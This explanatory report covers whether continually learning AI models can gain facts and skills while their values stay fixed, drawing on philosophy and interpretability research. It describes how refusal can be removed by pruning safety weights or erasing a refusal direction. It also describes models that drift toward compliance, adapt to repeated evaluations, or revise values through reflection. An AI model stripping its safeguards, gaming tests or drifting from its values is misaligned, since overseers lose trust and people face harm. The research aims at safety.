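# Letting deployed AI models learn facts and skills while keeping their values fixed

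## What it would mean for a deployed model to learn facts but keep its values

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of examples. Its developer trains, tests and releases it, after which it usually stops learning. Post-deployment learning is any lasting change to a model, in its internal numbers or in a stored memory, that comes from what it encounters after release. Many companies and researchers want it because a model whose knowledge ends on a fixed date falls behind new software, new laws and its users' habits. But learning could also change how the model responds when someone asks for help with a crime, or whether it tells the truth. One proposed answer is to let a released model learn new facts and skills while holding its values fixed. This can work only if knowledge and values are separable inside a trained model, which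 is far from obvious.

### How developers build and release a model

A language model consists mostly of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer takes in lists of numbers that represent the text so far, transforms them using its weights and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, and they change with the input.

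Training shows the model examples, measures its error (the loss, L) and works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error. A gradient update then moves all the weights, θ, a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and η sets the step size. The formula has no term for what a weight is for. If a weight that helps the model refuse dangerous requests also affects its error on a page about tax law, training on the page will move that weight. Knowledge and values are entangled when the same weights, or the same directions of change, serve both.

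Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training on internet-scale text. Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples, then adapts the model to a purpose. Alignment training is the part of fine-tuning that makes the model helpful and honest and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate responses and training makes the highly rated sort more likely. The developer then freezes the weights, evaluates the model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) stresses the importance of freezing the weights, since test results describe the model people use only because it is the same model that was tested.

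A chatbot can recall a user's name without any change to its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the name is stored in a separate database, which the model consults like a file attachment.

Developers have had their own reason to keep weights fixed. A network that trains on new material tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer describes it as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the toy networks of 35 years ago. The machine-learning researcher Stephanie Chan considers it less of a problem now, since large models have more capacity and developers can mix old data into the new training. Forgetting matters for safety because a model also learns to refuse to write malware, and new training could erase that too. The Oxford Initiative notes that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

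### A coding assistant that keeps learning

The Initiative uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, as its example. An ordinary CodeBot trains on code up to a cutoff date, passes its evaluation and serves users for months with the same weights, while the developer collects feedback for a second version. A continually learning CodeBot's weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, so the model in month six differs from both the month-one model and the one the evaluators tested.

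Those evaluators had found that CodeBot refused to write malware, gave limited help with known vulnerabilities and wrote secure code by default. Over six months, their report could become out of date in several ways. CodeBot could get better at exploiting vulnerabilities by discussing them with security researchers who have legitimate reasons to ask. Other users might respond to refusals by saying they are security professionals who need the code for a penetration test, and many of them are telling the truth or are just annoyed developers. If the updates reward satisfying users, they also reward giving in to them, so over thousands of conversations CodeBot would refuse less often, even though nobody attacked it. CodeBot might also become more cautious with anything that looks like a test, and then rerunning the old tests would miss the change.

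In the case of the refusals, part of what CodeBot learns may well be true. Perhaps most people who push back on a refusal do have a good reason. A careful human in the same job would notice this too, and might help more of them without caring any less about malware. Value drift is a change in a model's values that nobody chose. A model's behaviour can also change because it has better information, and an observer can't tell from a falling refusal rate which of these has happened.

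Chan (2025) argued in a conference keynote, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, that repeating the alignment training and safety tests after every round of learning would cost too much, and that a model may adapt to evaluations it faces repeatedly. Fixing the values is appealing because it could reduce the need for this repetition. If a developer could show that the safety-relevant part of a model had not changed, the old evaluation of that part would still be valid, however much the rest had learned. Some of the report on CodeBot would still be out of date, though, because the growth in hacking ability is a change in skill, which a scheme that fixes only values allows by design.

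### Facts, skills and values

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish a system's factual knowledge, its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). This report makes roughly the same division in everyday words. A fact is a claim about how things are that is true or false regardless of what anyone wants, such as the claim that a software library's March release renamed a function. A skill is the ability to do a kind of task, such as finding bugs in programs written in a little-used language.

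A value is a stable tendency, shown in a model's choices, to favour some outcomes or actions over others. CodeBot's refusal to write malware is an example. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it has feelings. "Propensity" is a broader term that also covers conversational styles that hardly anyone would call values. A model's safety behaviour consists of the values developers most want to keep, such as refusing harmful requests, being honest and accepting human oversight.

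These definitions are easy to apply to a renamed function or to malware, but harder to apply to a new medical guideline. Suppose a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should start treatment. Its guideline reports what trials found, such as fewer strokes and more dizziness. It also recommends earlier treatment, based on a judgment that avoiding the strokes is worth the side effects and the cost. A model trained on the guideline can learn the fact that the medical body now recommends earlier treatment. If the model already favoured following current medical guidance, its values may stay the same even though its advice to patients changes. But training on the same text may also change how the model weighs a longer life against daily discomfort, even in questions unrelated to blood pressure.

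No one would want to block every change in what a model prefers. Users of CodeBot want it to learn their team's coding conventions, which are small norms about how people ought to write code. Developers therefore need to separate the preferences that users may set from the values that users may not, and they can't do this just by distinguishing facts from values.

### Where a restriction could go

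A training program cannot carry out the instruction "leave the values alone" until someone turns it into an operation on weights or data.

The crudest option is to choose which weights may change. A developer can freeze some layers and train the others, hoping that the safety behaviour depends on the frozen ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little computing power, freezes all the original weights and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. The model then uses W + BA in place of the original matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. The developer can remove the addition later. But freezing W does not by itself protect the model's values, because the output depends on the sum, and BA can cancel what training had stored in W.

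A finer restriction limits the directions in which the weights can move. The weights can be treated as a single point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Suppose researchers find a subspace, a limited set of directions, along which movement alters refusals. They can then split every proposed update g into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and drop the inside part. This is called projection, and if the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the permitted update is g − UUᵀg. The algebra is exact, so the only uncertainty is whether U captures the right directions and whether they are still the right ones after the weights have moved a long way.

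Rehearsal leaves the weights free to change and preserves old behaviour by mixing earlier examples, such as refusals of dangerous requests, into the new training. In effect, the developer minimises L_new + λL_old, where L_new and L_old are the losses on the new and earlier examples. A larger λ protects the old behaviour more strongly and may slow the new learning. Elastic weight consolidation, a related method, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

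Developers can also restrict what the model learns from, for example by admitting software documentation and rejecting an essay that excuses fraud. In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, Subramani, Arike and colleagues doubt that such filters will stop an attacker. Their third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, points out that a company offering fine-tuning today can screen a customer's whole dataset at once, whereas a model that learns continually may receive the same material in pieces that each look harmless. CodeBot's users create the same problem without any attacker, since each complaint about a refusal is innocent and only their combined effect moves the model's threshold for refusing.

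Finally, new knowledge can stay out of the main weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up documents and places them in the model's input. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees a clear safety advantage in this, because people can delete a bad document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Google's Titans design is somewhere between retrieval and changing the main weights. As Transformer describes it, a small memory module updates its own weights when something surprising happens, while the core model stays frozen.

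The Initiative has suggested that regulators could require developers to make a similar separation, which it calls compartmentalisation. A model's architecture would have "stable" components that hold the safety behaviour and "plastic" components that learn from use. The Initiative lists this idea beside others, such as detailed logs of what a model has learned, and says that none of them is fully developed. Compartmentalisation is still far off. As the Initiative's remark about the missing firewall implies, today's models have no stable component, so someone would have to build one.

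Chan came to a similar idea from philosophy. W. V. Quine pictured a person's beliefs as a web, with experience at the edges and the rules of logic near the centre, where people hold beliefs more tightly. Chan places fundamental values at the centre too and asks, without proposing a design, whether existing methods, including elastic weight consolidation, could give a network "core beliefs modules" that do not change. Such modules would go further than Quine's picture, since a tightly held belief can still be revised. In slides from February 2026, Chan mentions research suggesting that networks may already learn in a layered way, with inner "beliefs" that are harder to shift. One of the findings there is that a skill is hard to isolate from the broad foundation beneath it, which seems to make it harder to find the core in a module of its own. Chan also raises two questions that no training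 method can settle: whether the inner beliefs are the right ones, and how flexible people want a model's values to be.

### Bounded and unbounded updates

Subramani and colleagues ask how far a model can drift from the version its developer tested. They call updates unbounded if the model can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) that was extensively evaluated before release, and bounded if it stays within some distance of that checkpoint. They also distinguish legible updates, such as notes in plain text, from inscrutable ones, such as most changes to weights. They treat both distinctions as matters of degree, and consider the risks much more severe when updates are both unbounded and inscrutable. In that case, nobody can find a changed goal by reading a text file, or remove the memories once the model has drifted too far.

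Bounding how far a model can change is a cruder aim than fixing its values, because a bound limits everything the model might learn. Fixing values would let the model's knowledge change freely and keep only its values near their starting point. A bound also needs a measure of distance, and distance between weights is a doubtful proxy for distance between behaviours, because a small change to the weights in one direction could affect behaviour more than a large change in another.

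Subramani and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will publicly offer models with unbounded, opaque updates. They expect open-source developers to do so once the techniques are common, which could push companies to follow if such models are much more capable. Companies might also reserve these models for internal research. The paper quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing entirely new fields of knowledge would require continual changes to the weights, because no amount of text in a model's input could convey centuries of unfamiliar ideas. If Byrnes is right, the pressure to let weights change will be greatest for the most ambitious uses.

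### How far released models learn as of late 2026

No leading developer has announced a general-purpose model whose weights change while people talk to it, but learning without weight changes has spread. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by whether they store what they learn in the current conversation, in an external store that lasts across sessions, or in the parameters. They describe the first two as already in wide use and weight changes after release as still under research. Coding agents, for example, keep instruction files and "skill" files that carry lessons forward, which Subramani and colleagues count as early and very weak continual learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text a model processes when it responds.

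Results from practice are modest. The research group Epoch AI has models play a long strategy board game, Earthborne Rangers. In its early runs, scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play. By the time of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, leading models were averaging above the median human. That is a large improvement, but it could come from new models playing better from their first game, without learning anything between games.

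Narrower products have gone further. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on live user feedback and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Each cycle can adjust all the weights, and Cursor tests the new version before releasing it. This is still the usual sequence of training, testing and release, but the speed leaves little time for testing.

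Research is moving towards models that update themselves. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues published *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. According to a commentary of the same title (Downes, 2026), the test required a model with 27 billion parameters to find and repair the fault in a damaged copy of itself, and larger models did better at this. Repairing known damage falls far short of learning on the job, but it does show a model making useful changes to weights directly.

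Few released systems keep learning by updating their weights, so most evidence on whether values survive learning has to come from ordinary fine-tuning. Chan calls fine-tuning a weak form of continual learning, and even fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened safety behaviour.

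## Whether beliefs and values can be separated in principle

If harmless training weakens a model's safety behaviour only because of how engineers build models today, a better design could fix the problem. It would be harder to fix if no mind could revise its beliefs without also revising what it cares about. Philosophers have debated whether this is possible since David Hume in the eighteenth century, and decision theorists have formalised parts of the argument as theorems.

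### The case for separation

Hume's best-known contribution to this question is the gap between "is" and "ought". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen writes that, apart from trivial cases, a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion needs evaluative content in its premises. The trials behind the new blood-pressure guideline, for example, could not show by themselves that doctors ought to treat earlier. So a model could learn every fact in a medical library and no new value would follow from them. But a gradient update can still change what the model prefers, even when nothing in the data implies that it should, because training is not a chain of valid inferences.

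Hume's followers also distinguish beliefs from desires when they explain action. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes the difference as one of "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, so a person who finds the fridge empty should stop believing that there is milk in it. A desire moves a person to change the world to match it, as when someone who wants milk goes out to buy some. On the Humean theory of motivation, nobody acts without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* gives the example of someone who judges that an antibiotic would cure an infection but has no motivation to take it, because she neither wants a cure nor thinks she ought to seek one. *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) defends a strong version of the theory, on which reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises. If that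 is right, reasoning from facts alone could never change a model's values.

Rationalists disagree. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, argues that beliefs about what one ought to do can play a more independent part in motivation. Others propose "besires", single states that are both beliefs and desires. Michael Smith objected that no state can have both directions of fit. A lecturer answers, in notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, that the two directions may apply to different things, since someone who believes that racism is wrong wants less racism but does not want to change whether it is wrong. But these disputes are about beliefs that already contain an "ought", so both camps can agree that a model may learn a function's new name without gaining a motive.

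Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of how to pursue one's aims rationally, makes the separation exact. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains, it gives an agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each consequence, and a probability function, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possibility. The agent chooses the act a with the highest expected utility:

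EU(a) = Σ P(s) U(a, s)

The expected utility sum runs over the possible states of the world, s. When evidence e arrives, Bayes' rule replaces P(s) with P(e | s) P(s) / P(e). The rule doesn't involve utility, so learning this way leaves U unchanged, whereas a gradient update isn't guaranteed to leave a model's values unchanged.

Suppose such an agent advises on a treatment that either cures the patient, which is worth +10, or does serious harm, which is worth −100. Doing nothing is worth 0. At first the agent believes that the chance of harm is 20%, and then a large trial persuades it that the chance is 5%. The expected value of treating changes as follows:

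- Before the trial: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × (−100) = −12
- After the trial: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = +4.5

The advice changes from "don't treat" to "treat" once the believed risk drops below one in eleven, even though the agent gives harm to patients the same weight as before. Value drift could cause the same change: an agent that still put the risk at 20% but now valued the harm at only −17.5 would also get an expected value of +4.5. An observer who saw only the new advice could not tell whether the agent's beliefs or its values had changed, so changed behaviour alone does not prove value drift.

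Unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that values are stable either. If the believed risk fell to 5% while the weight on harm grew to −430, the value of treating would still be −12. A difference in values would show up in a case where everyone agrees on the odds. If the risk were known to be 20%, the agent that learned from the trial would refuse to treat, while the agent that had stopped minding harm would go ahead. This test is harder to run on a real model, because the model may not accept the odds stated in a question.

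### Words that describe and judge at once

Hume's gap assumes that people can sort what they say into descriptions and evaluations, but many ordinary words are hard to sort this way. "Cruel", "generous" and "rude" seem to both describe and evaluate, whereas "good" and "wrong" evaluate while describing very little. Philosophers call the concepts behind words like "cruel" thick.

Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue that a value judgement can follow from a plain description. If a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect, then it is rude, and if it is rude, it is bad in a way. Väyrynen sets out the usual reply, which applies the same argument to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. If an act is an overt sexual display, then it is lewd, and if it is lewd, it is bad in a way. But many people accept that an act was an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it, without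 contradicting themselves. Perhaps, then, "rude" also brings in a value that the description did not contain.

Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that the word "cruel" both evaluates and describes, and that the two uses can't be separated. Someone who calls a child's teacher very cruel has criticised him, and can't then call him a very good teacher without some explanation. But a historian can also use the word to explain why a regime provoked rebellions. Putnam denies that "cruel" can be split into a negative attitude and a neutral description such as "causes deep suffering", because that description fits the wrong acts. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel, while someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to keep them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim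 never feels obvious pain. John McDowell had argued more generally that an outsider with no grasp of a community's moral outlook could not predict how its members would apply such a word to new cases.

In *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, Bergström (2002) responds to Putnam's earlier writings that a speaker can say John may truthfully be described as considerate, and add that this leaves open whether being considerate is good. This conveys the factual content, but only by using the disputed word again, and Putnam had complained that doing so makes the idea of a factual component trivial. I think the best reply available to defenders of separation is Stephan Burton's, which Väyrynen describes.

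On this analysis, "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The judgment is still a distinct part of the meaning, even though no neutral description covers exactly the acts that people call selfish.

Putnam argues that "cruel" both describes and evaluates, but he allows that people can know an act is cruel and feel no motive to refrain from it. He does require that they once shared the relevant ethical outlook and can still enter into it, at least in imagination. An atheist historian can work out which remarks a medieval court would have called blasphemous without wanting to punish anyone. Likewise, a model has to represent moral outlooks to follow a history book, but it need not adopt each one. Putnam's argument is a bigger problem for any plan to sort training sentences into facts and values, because "the emperor was cruel"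 belongs in both categories.

### When the world model changes

Values refer to things in the world, and learning can change what an agent believes exists. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The goal has not changed, but the agent can no longer work out which states satisfy it.

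De Blanc's repair is to translate. A map φ takes each state s in the new model to a probability distribution over states t in the old one, and the agent values the new state at the average of the old values:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U_old(t)

De Blanc finds φ by looking for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models simulate each other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back should give nearly the same prediction as using the original model alone. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent's sensors will show.

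He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The corridor turns out to have five squares. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the old second and third squares. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to everything else, as most people would expect.

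That goal was easy because the agent can see when it has reached the end of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square instead, the same map would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. It is hard to say whether this is faithful to the original goal, because nothing in that goal covers a fifth square. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models.

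He also considers defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same kind of thing no matter how its theories change. But an input such as a reward signal is only a proxy for what the designers want, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

Most learning after release does not cause this problem. Learning that a function has been renamed, for example, does not change a model's concepts of harm and honesty. The problem arises when new knowledge replaces the concepts that a value depends on. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, by Subramani and colleagues, describes a hypothetical model that values conscious welfare and then becomes convinced that consciousness, as people ordinarily understand it, does not exist. The model might go on valuing the intuitive concept, find something else to value, or conclude that nothing matters. An instruction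 to keep its values fixed does not settle which of these it should do. Someone would have to supply a rule for translating the old value into the new concepts, and choosing that rule is partly a value judgment.

### What an observer can infer from behaviour

Even if an agent has separate beliefs and values, an outsider who wants to check that only the beliefs have changed must be able to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an outsider cannot do this from the agent's behaviour without further assumptions.

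Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, p(R) = π, which specifies the person's action in every situation. They assume that the observer knows π perfectly. Even then, every possible reward function fits π when paired with some planner, because a planner can output π whatever the reward.

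A doctor who prescribes the right antibiotics may want patients to recover and be good at achieving that. The same prescriptions could also come from a doctor who wants patients to stay ill but reliably picks the worst way to keep them ill, or from one who wants nothing and prescribes by rote.

Scientists usually choose among such competing explanations by preferring simpler ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given explanation. This doesn't rule out the wrong explanations, because turning a planner and a reward into their opposites adds very little to the program. The explanation that the doctor perversely fails to do harm is therefore about as simple as the explanation that the doctor competently heals. The explanation that the doctor acts by rote is among the simplest of all, because it contains little beyond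 the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation is more complex than these degenerate ones, since it must record the details of every human bias. All the results assume a "reasonable" programming language, as a contrived one could make any explanation short.

People can judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that people did not get these from observation. A developer could write such assumptions down. A developer can also examine a model's weights and training data, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only behaviour. This extra evidence might rule out the perverse explanations of the model's behaviour, but somebody would still have to decide which internal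 quantity counts as a want.

Assuming that the agent is perfectly rational does not remove the ambiguity either. In the version of expected utility theory that Richard Jeffrey devised, probabilities and utilities both attach to propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave the theory its existence and uniqueness theorems. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that if A can come true in two mutually exclusive ways, A₁ and A₂, its utility is

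U(A) = [P(A₁) U(A₁) + P(A₂) U(A₂)] / P(A)

The value of a swim depends on the chance of getting a cramp, the value of swimming with a cramp depends on the chance of drowning, and so on. Under Bolker's axioms, this regress never ends, so no proposition has a value independent of the agent's beliefs.

As a result, several pairs of probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences. Set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at 0, and choose a constant c for which 1 + cU(A) is positive for every A. Then the pair

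P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + cU(A))

obeys Jeffrey's formula and ranks every proposition as the old pair did. Take a fruit grower who thinks that frost tonight is 50% likely and gives frost a utility of −1 and a mild night +1. With c = 0.5, the same preferences fit a grower who thinks that frost is only 25% likely but gives it a utility of −2, with about +0.67 for a mild night. One of them is gloomier about the weather and the other minds frost more, and their preferences are identical.

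There are several ways to avoid this problem. If utilities have no upper or lower limit, c has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique. Leonard Savage's older theory gives outcomes values of their own and has agents compare gambles on them, but Broome notes that this can require agents to imagine impossible bets, such as a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. Broome also allows that complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes whose value depends on no further belief. A more practical option with a language model is to ask it how likely frost is, which helps to the extent that its answer reflects the probability it acts on.

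### Values that change through reflection

An agent may also revise its values by thinking about them. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. In his clearest example, utilitarianism, people start with ordinary moral intuitions, notice that concern for welfare would account for many of them, and end up caring mainly about welfare. Ngo sees a trade-off between simplicity and preserving existing values, which he calls "conservatism". For example, someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only as a means to welfare, and start lying when lying would increase welfare.

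An agent's values depend on its knowledge because it builds them out of the concepts it uses to understand the world. Ngo remarks that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. Learning a new concept can therefore let an agent form a simple value that it could not have formed before. Ngo also describes the reverse process, value concretization. For example, an AI that values acquiring resources might end up valuing only money if it is then trained only in environments where money is the sole resource.

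One commenter on the post doubts that a rational agent would do any of this. If it cares about X, Y and Z, discovering a principle W that generates all of them gives it no reason to care about W instead. It could use W as a shortcut and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. The commenter thinks that humans come to value their abstractions because they forget which of their aims were ends and which were means.

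Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to keep. When two moral rules conflict, an agent without a broader principle may have no defined way to choose between them. The commenter's counterexample is a person who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute, and who need not change that wish after learning what the whole machine does. The example works because the wish is so precise, but safety behaviour is rarely defined that precisely. "Refuse harmful requests" leaves much of what counts as harm undefined, so Ngo's argument applies more strongly to it than to the wish about the gear.

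Ngo grants that the idea is very speculative. He also expects early versions of highly general AI to be more conservative about their values than people are, because they will have less need to limit complexity.

Subramani and colleagues think that learning after release could start this process. A model trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these goals conflict, and may resolve the conflict by ranking one goal above the others. It may also face unfamiliar situations in which human preferences give no clear answer. A change in its picture of the world could also prompt it to reconsider its values, as happened to the philosopher Derek Parfit. He concluded that personal identity consists only in psychological continuity, and argued from this that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. Developers may even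 encourage such reflection. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them. A model without memory loses such conclusions when the conversation ends, but a model that keeps learning can store them.

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them. The objections are that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and that developers might train it not to question its instructions. Subramani and colleagues answer that planning already involves dropping subgoals that aren't worth pursuing, so even an agent built purely for capability will be in the habit of questioning goals. They concede that it is less clear whether this habit would extend to the agent's highest aims. They also think it plausible that thorough character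 training would keep reflection from overriding good values. They rely largely on analogies with people, which make it reasonable to worry that an agent would revise its goals but don't establish how likely that is.

If Sinhababu's strong Humean view is correct, reflection can change an agent's values only through a desire the agent already has, such as a desire for its values to be coherent. A developer might then try to weaken that desire, or strengthen the model's conservatism to counteract it. But Subramani and colleagues point out that systematization can lead to concern for animals as well as to killing everyone who might suffer, so preventing a model from revising its values would rule out the good change along with the bad one.

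### What argument can settle

A deployed model's values can count as separate from its beliefs if learning leaves its choices unchanged wherever the relevant beliefs are the same. The values need not be stored in one place. For example, a model that would reject an option with a known 20% risk before learning should still reject it afterwards if its relevant beliefs haven't changed. A programmer can already build such an agent, with one table for probabilities, another for utilities and a learning rule that changes only the probabilities. Separation is therefore possible, at least while the concepts used to define the utilities still apply after the agent learns more.

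A programmer can build an agent that stores only a list of situations and the action to take in each. No part of this agent holds a belief or a value, so an observer who distinguishes between the two is imposing that distinction. Training determines where a language model falls between this design and one that stores beliefs and values separately, so arguments about the nature of belief cannot settle the question.

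In humans, beliefs and values do not seem easy to separate. The essay *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that a human value is spread through the whole mind rather than being a single chunk of brain matter, a single concept or a single plan. It leaves open whether a more cleanly built mind could keep its values apart from the rest. Finding out whether a particular network can do so requires measuring its weights and activations.

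## Searching for values inside trained models

A developer who wants a model to keep refusing dangerous requests while it learns needs to know what inside the model to protect. Researchers have searched both the weights and the activations, mostly for refusal, because it is easy to recognise and count. Many findings about "safety" in this literature are therefore only about refusal and might not hold for other values, such as honesty or acceptance of oversight.

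### Deleting weights

Engineers invented pruning to shrink networks by setting unimportant weights to zero. It can also help locate a behaviour, since a researcher can delete some weights and see what stops working. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, did this with two Llama 2 chat models. One of their scores for the importance of a weight w was

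I(w) = |w · ∂L/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss L would change if w became zero. They calculated it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions.

Deleting the weights with the highest safety scores stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing harmful requests, but it also cut the model's average accuracy on six standard language tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would achieve. Wei and colleagues then deleted only the weights that scored high for safety but not for ordinary instructions. These were less than 3% of all weights, and without them the model complied with nearly every harmful test request while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. A similar method, which removed directions from each weight matrix, needed to remove fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions, or about 2.5%.

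Wei and colleagues found that freezing the small safety region gave little protection against fine-tuning, despite hopes in 2024 that a developer could freeze it and train the rest of the model. They thought the region's small size might explain why safety training is so easy to undo. The 3% of weights counted as the safety region also excludes weights that serve both safety and general ability, and those include most of the weights that matter most for refusal.

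If a model has a safety region, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same weights. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) checked this for four published methods, including Wei's, using ten collections. They divided the number of weights in all ten regions by the number in at least one. For most settings the result was between 0.28 and 0.72. With Wei's scores, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 after they removed the weights that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

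This measure is demanding because a single unusual collection can lower it. Ten random selections of a few per cent of the weights would barely overlap, so the methods are detecting something real. But a developer who froze the region found with one collection would leave out many weights that the methods would have picked with another.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Wei and colleagues trained probes on Llama 2's attention heads, the components that carry information between words. For more than half of the heads, the probes distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Yet deleting the most predictive heads removed refusals less cleanly than deleting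 the weights the team had found by subtraction.

Models can largely distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones before anyone trains them to refuse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured how often a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random benign one. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.94 on three models without alignment training and 0.95 to 0.98 on their aligned versions. A classifier that only counted the words in the prompt scored about 0.84.

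Researchers have to change an activation to find out whether it causes a behaviour. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction like this that controlled refusal. When they erased it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too, including one for the benefits of yoga, which a model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

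Later work has complicated this result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (February 2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal, including those made for safety reasons and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that there are families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found the same year that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still help with it.

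That resembles the difference between a belief and a value. Lee and colleagues saw something similar after they trained six models on a hundred harmful examples each. The models almost never refused any more, but the original probe still ranked most harmful prompts above benign ones, although its scores had often shifted so far that the old cut-off no longer worked. The training had removed the value and left the knowledge, which is different from what a developer needs in order to let a model keep learning while its values stay fixed.

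Lee and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran the original and the damaged model on the same text and, at one layer, replaced the damaged model's activations with the original's. Refusals returned abruptly once the patched layer was deep enough (layer 15 of 32 in one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B). Activations copied from a harmless prompt restored almost no refusals. The damaged model's upper layers could evidently still produce a refusal if they received the right input.

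An earlier paper, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Shen Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), also reported a small band of neighbouring layers in the middle of the network that are crucial for telling malicious questions from normal ones. According to Baek's seminar slides on the paper, the researchers measured how similar the activations were at each layer for two normal questions, and then for a normal and a malicious one. Both pairs were about equally similar in the early layers, but their similarity began to differ in the middle layers. To find the edges of the band, the researchers scaled the weights of candidate layers up or down and counted how often the model refused innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The band covered layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini.

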